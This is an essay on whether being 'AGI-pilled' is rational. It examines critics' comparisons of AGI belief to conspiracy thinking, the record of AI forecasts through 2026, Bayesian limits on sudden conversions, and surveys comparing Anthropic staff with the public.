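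A tester who felt the AGI because GPT-4.5 gave wise advice did so without good grounds. People learn over a lifetime that anyone who talks thoughtfully can usually think, and a fluent chatbot triggers that expectation whether or not it can think. Much simpler programs have done the same. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which imitated a therapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

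Such a feeling can be a response to good evidence. Someone who gives a model work that would take them a week and watches it finish by lunchtime has learned something about what it can do, and may be alarmed before they have revised any forecast. But the evidence covers only that kind of work, and AGI would have to do most other kinds as well.

Some philosophers doubt that belief and feeling can be separated so neatly. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people whose reactions and habits regularly go against what they sincerely say are somewhere between believing and not believing. On his view, the engineer only half believes her 70 percent estimate, and Leike was asking his colleagues to fully believe what they already said. Gendler would count the engineer as a believer with the wrong habits, while Schwitzgebel would want to see how she treats the next safety test. The disagreement matters for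 surveys and interviews with executives, which mostly record what people say.

People can train their reactions deliberately. An engineer could give each new model the hardest parts of her own job, and her feelings would then depend at least partly on how well the models did. She could also chant with her colleagues, but that might work just as well at a company 30 years away from AGI.

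## What conversion language implies about belief in AI progress

Some critics treat the way believers talk about AGI as evidence against the belief. Heaven (2025) makes the fullest case in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an MIT Technology Review article that also circulated as *Are you feeling it?*. Heaven describes engineers who mention AGI as a given, as if they knew something he didn't, though none of them could tell him what it was. He also cites *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Heaven takes its message to be that people either see what is coming or they don't.

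Heaven quotes Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, an anthropologist of religion according to Holo's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025). Cohen told Heaven that conspiracy theories are mainly about revealing a hidden truth, and that people talk about AGI the same way. Cohen began his career studying People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong.

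The critics' argument comes down to three steps:

1. People who think AGI is near talk of awakening, and of insiders who see what outsiders miss.
2. Such talk is a mark of faith or conspiracy thinking.
3. So the belief rests on something other than evidence.

Heaven comes close to this conclusion but doesn't fully commit to it. He calls a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality", but he also writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory and that he isn't dismissing what AI researchers have achieved.

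The first step is true of some believers, such as Aschenbrenner, who was serious. But many people who say "AGI-pilled" are joking, and Heaven makes the same joke in a subheading about how Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled. People also use "-pilled" about protein shakes, so a listener can't infer much from the slang about how someone reasons.

Even when believers use conversion language in earnest, it doesn't show that their belief is false, because people can hold a true belief religiously. Suppose a club in 1900 had met every Sunday to sing hymns about powered flight and had expelled anyone who doubted it. Its members would have been proved right within four years, but an observer trying to judge whether a machine could fly would have had to study engines and wings rather than the hymns.

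The argument works better as a warning about testimony. If the club's members would have believed in flight whatever the engineers found, their confidence gave nobody else a reason to believe in it. Similarly, a thousand AI researchers who are sure of AGI because their friends are sure should provide about as much evidence as one. Critics can fairly make this argument about people in San Francisco, but they would need to show how those people formed their views, and quoting their vocabulary doesn't show that.

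Believers can make the same accusation against skeptics. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought AGI was perhaps five years away. When Heaven said this sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called the idea "completely backwards" and said the real article of faith was believing AGI wouldn't come. He admitted that nobody knows for sure. His reply has the same weakness as the original charge, since it is about his opponents' state of mind.

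### Can anyone refute it?

Heaven's more serious charge is that nobody can debunk an idea that keeps changing. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, doubts that language models will reach human level, but he told Heaven "you can't prove it's not true". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* makes the related complaint that definitions of AGI vary in ways that suit the companies and enthusiasts using them.

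Heaven's main example is GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. They moved their predictions later rather than concluding that AGI was unattainable, or unattainable with a language model. Heaven compares this to the excuses people make when a prophecy fails, but a reasonable forecaster also moves a date later after bad news. The believers' response would be more damning if they had kept the same date, or if they had been ready to count an impressive GPT-5 as evidence for their view but a disappointing one as neutral.

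The AI results of 2026 are a better test because many people had made numerical forecasts beforehand. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

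Todd's own forecasts for mathematics were little better. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

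Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he might be expected to like this finding. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering to forecasters. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence don't show much about forecasters in general. The two records are also fairly consistent if company leaders tend to be right about the direction of progress but too early about the date.

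Forecasts about AI can be proved wrong, and in 2026 many were, mostly the cautious ones. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, had told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is right around the corner, a position that was hard to defend by the end of 2026.

But Heaven is right about the undated claim that "AGI is coming." It has no agreed test either, so a believer can repeat it forever. The mathematical results don't settle it, because a system might prove theorems and still be unable to run a small office for a month. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Todd found no large effect on economic growth or employment so far, which is what he and most forecasters had expected.

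### Can a sudden conversion be rational?

The pill metaphor includes a single moment after which everything looks different, and probability theory is relevant to such moments. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how courts had convicted them. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly take care to seem virtuous.

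The courts' mistake was to let opposite findings both count in favour of guilt. If one result would raise your confidence in a claim, its absence must lower it, and the possible rises and falls have to balance once you weight each by how likely it is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(H) is your probability for the hypothesis now, and P(H|E) is what it would be if you saw the evidence. Your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow.

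Suppose H is that AGI will arrive by 2035, and you think there is a 50 percent chance that the next big model will be good. A good model would move you to 60 percent and a poor one to 10 percent. Then today you should be at

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

Someone contradicts herself if she puts the probability that AGI is near at 10 percent today, but knows that a good model would raise her estimate to 60 percent and thinks such a model is as likely as not. Those beliefs already imply a probability of at least 30 percent.

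Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the rule to fear of an AI catastrophe. He had noticed that people became much more worried each time a new model came out, even when they could have predicted that the model would be better. In his example, someone gives an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, then three years away, will be "scary smart". She puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so her overall estimate should be 42 percent.

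Carlsmith uses the example to correct a common misunderstanding. This person can predict that she will probably become more worried, since she expects a scary model four times out of five. That is allowed because the likely rise is small (8 points) and the unlikely fall is large (32 points). But she can't expect to become more worried on average.

The rule also limits how often anyone should expect a big conversion. People should see at most a 50 percent chance that their probability will later double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 10 percent should see at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching 90 percent, because a higher chance would by itself put the average of their future probabilities above 10 percent. Sudden conversions can be rational, but they should be rare, and a community in which nearly everyone has had one was probably reasoning badly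 beforehand.

Conversion by a single demonstration also requires that demonstration to be very strong evidence. For example, raising a probability from 10 percent to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81, from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1. The demonstration must therefore be 81 times more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off. If it had an 81 percent chance of occurring when AGI is near, it could have only a 1 percent chance otherwise.

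Few product launches are evidence that strong, because AI companies choose what to show and would give impressive demonstrations whether or not AGI is near. A demonstration that is twice as likely if AGI is near should move someone from 10 percent to about 18. Four surprises, each three times as likely if AGI is near, would justify the whole jump from 10 to 90 percent (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81) only if they were independent, and results from the same few companies using similar methods are not. Someone may have had grounds for making that jump over the course of 2026, but almost certainly not for making it in an afternoon with a chatbot, at least if 10 percent was a considered estimate.

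Most people who gave AGI a 10 percent chance had probably never worked out what they would think after seeing different evidence, so a sudden jump in their estimate may correct an old mistake. Carlsmith describes making such a mistake in a report on AI risk, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together, these estimates implied that once such AI existed, he would put the risk of catastrophe at only about 8 percent. When he imagined facing a machine that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he decided that 5 percent had been too low.

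He changed his mind because he compared two of his own numbers and found that he didn't believe what they implied, not because a new model had come out. His account is about catastrophe, but people can change their minds about when AGI will arrive in the same way.

Carlsmith also describes the less flattering kind of shock, which came when he tried one of the new language models. He felt that AI had become real, although he had been expecting roughly that rate of progress. He realised that some part of him had never imagined simply talking to an intelligent machine. He now tries to give the reactions he expects to have some weight in advance, but he makes exceptions. For example, someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that.

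A convert who has corrected a mistake should be able to say what it was, as Carlsmith does, so that other people can check whether they have made it too. The phrase "I got AGI-pilled" doesn't identify a mistake. It also suggests that the change can't be reversed, as in the film, but anyone who is 90 percent confident has to allow for evidence that would lower their confidence. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who are nearly certain of doom.

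### Pilled as a compliment

On 24 June 2026, roon, the OpenAI employee who had described "AGI-pilled" as a San Francisco word for people who reason well about the future, posted that most intelligent people cannot stomach being AGI-pilled. The remark implies that many clever people disagree because they find the conclusion too upsetting to accept, even though they can follow the argument.

The remark may be partly right. People do avoid thinking about their own deaths, and a machine that could do their job better is also unpleasant to think about. But the remark turns disagreement into a character defect. When intelligent people come to expect AGI, their agreement counts as support for the belief, and when they don't, their disagreement is put down to squeamishness. Spee described a similar pattern. To avoid it, roon would need a way to identify squeamish people other than by their opinions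 about AGI.

Todd underestimated AI progress even though he was clearly willing to take the idea of AGI seriously. He has explained that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't see that a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. If someone that interested in AGI could make such ordinary mistakes, other people's caution doesn't need a special psychological explanation.

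Critics, too, explain belief in AGI by the believer's psychology. Vallor told Heaven that the idea of giving birth to machine gods is "very flattering to the ego". That may well be true of some believers, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

Once "AGI-pilled" is a compliment, people also have a reason to claim the label whatever they think. This is likely to matter most in hiring, where an applicant can guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Employers have their own reasons to encourage the belief. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because otherwise the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well. Such incentives make the number of people who say they believe less informative.

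### Dates and probabilities

A probability with a date attached is harder to use as a sign of group membership than a label like "AGI-pilled". On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after Minimal AGI.

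Legg's estimate in that earlier interview was 50 percent by 2028. If the two deadlines are the same, raising it to 65 percent required only evidence about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That is a modest revision for a year in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and "pilled" implies a much larger change of mind. The word also implies more certainty than Legg expressed, since he left a 35 percent chance of being wrong.

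Other forecasters give much later dates for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Legg and the panel could both be right about their own milestones, since in 2028 a machine might do what most people can and still take another 20 years to beat the best tax lawyers, editors and structural engineers. They probably disagree about full AGI, which Legg's figures put in the early or middle 2030s. A reader might reasonably move the panel's dates earlier, because the institute polled it in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, and because superforecasters had been the slowest group in Todd's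 comparison. These forecasts would be hard to compare if people had recorded only who was AGI-pilled.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, all surveyed in August, and says that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

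One explanation is that Anthropic's staff know more about AI, because they see new models early and use them all day. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. According to the Korean summary, the researchers favoured this kind of explanation. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the researchers thought the groups differed in their experience of AI rather than in their views of how the labour market works.

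The other explanation is selection. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Someone who thought AI was about to stall had little reason to apply, so the staff might have given the same answers before they joined. They also do the kinds of work that AI speeds up most, such as programming, and many have a financial stake in the company's success.

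The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because both groups answered it only once, after the staff had joined. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later made the staff's optimism about discoveries look justified, but it didn't show where the optimism came from. Anthropic could investigate this by asking the same questions of new recruits and of people who turned down its job offers, once before the recruits start and again a year later. If the recruits' expectations rose much more than the other group's, they probably learned something by working there, though perhaps only what their colleagues think.
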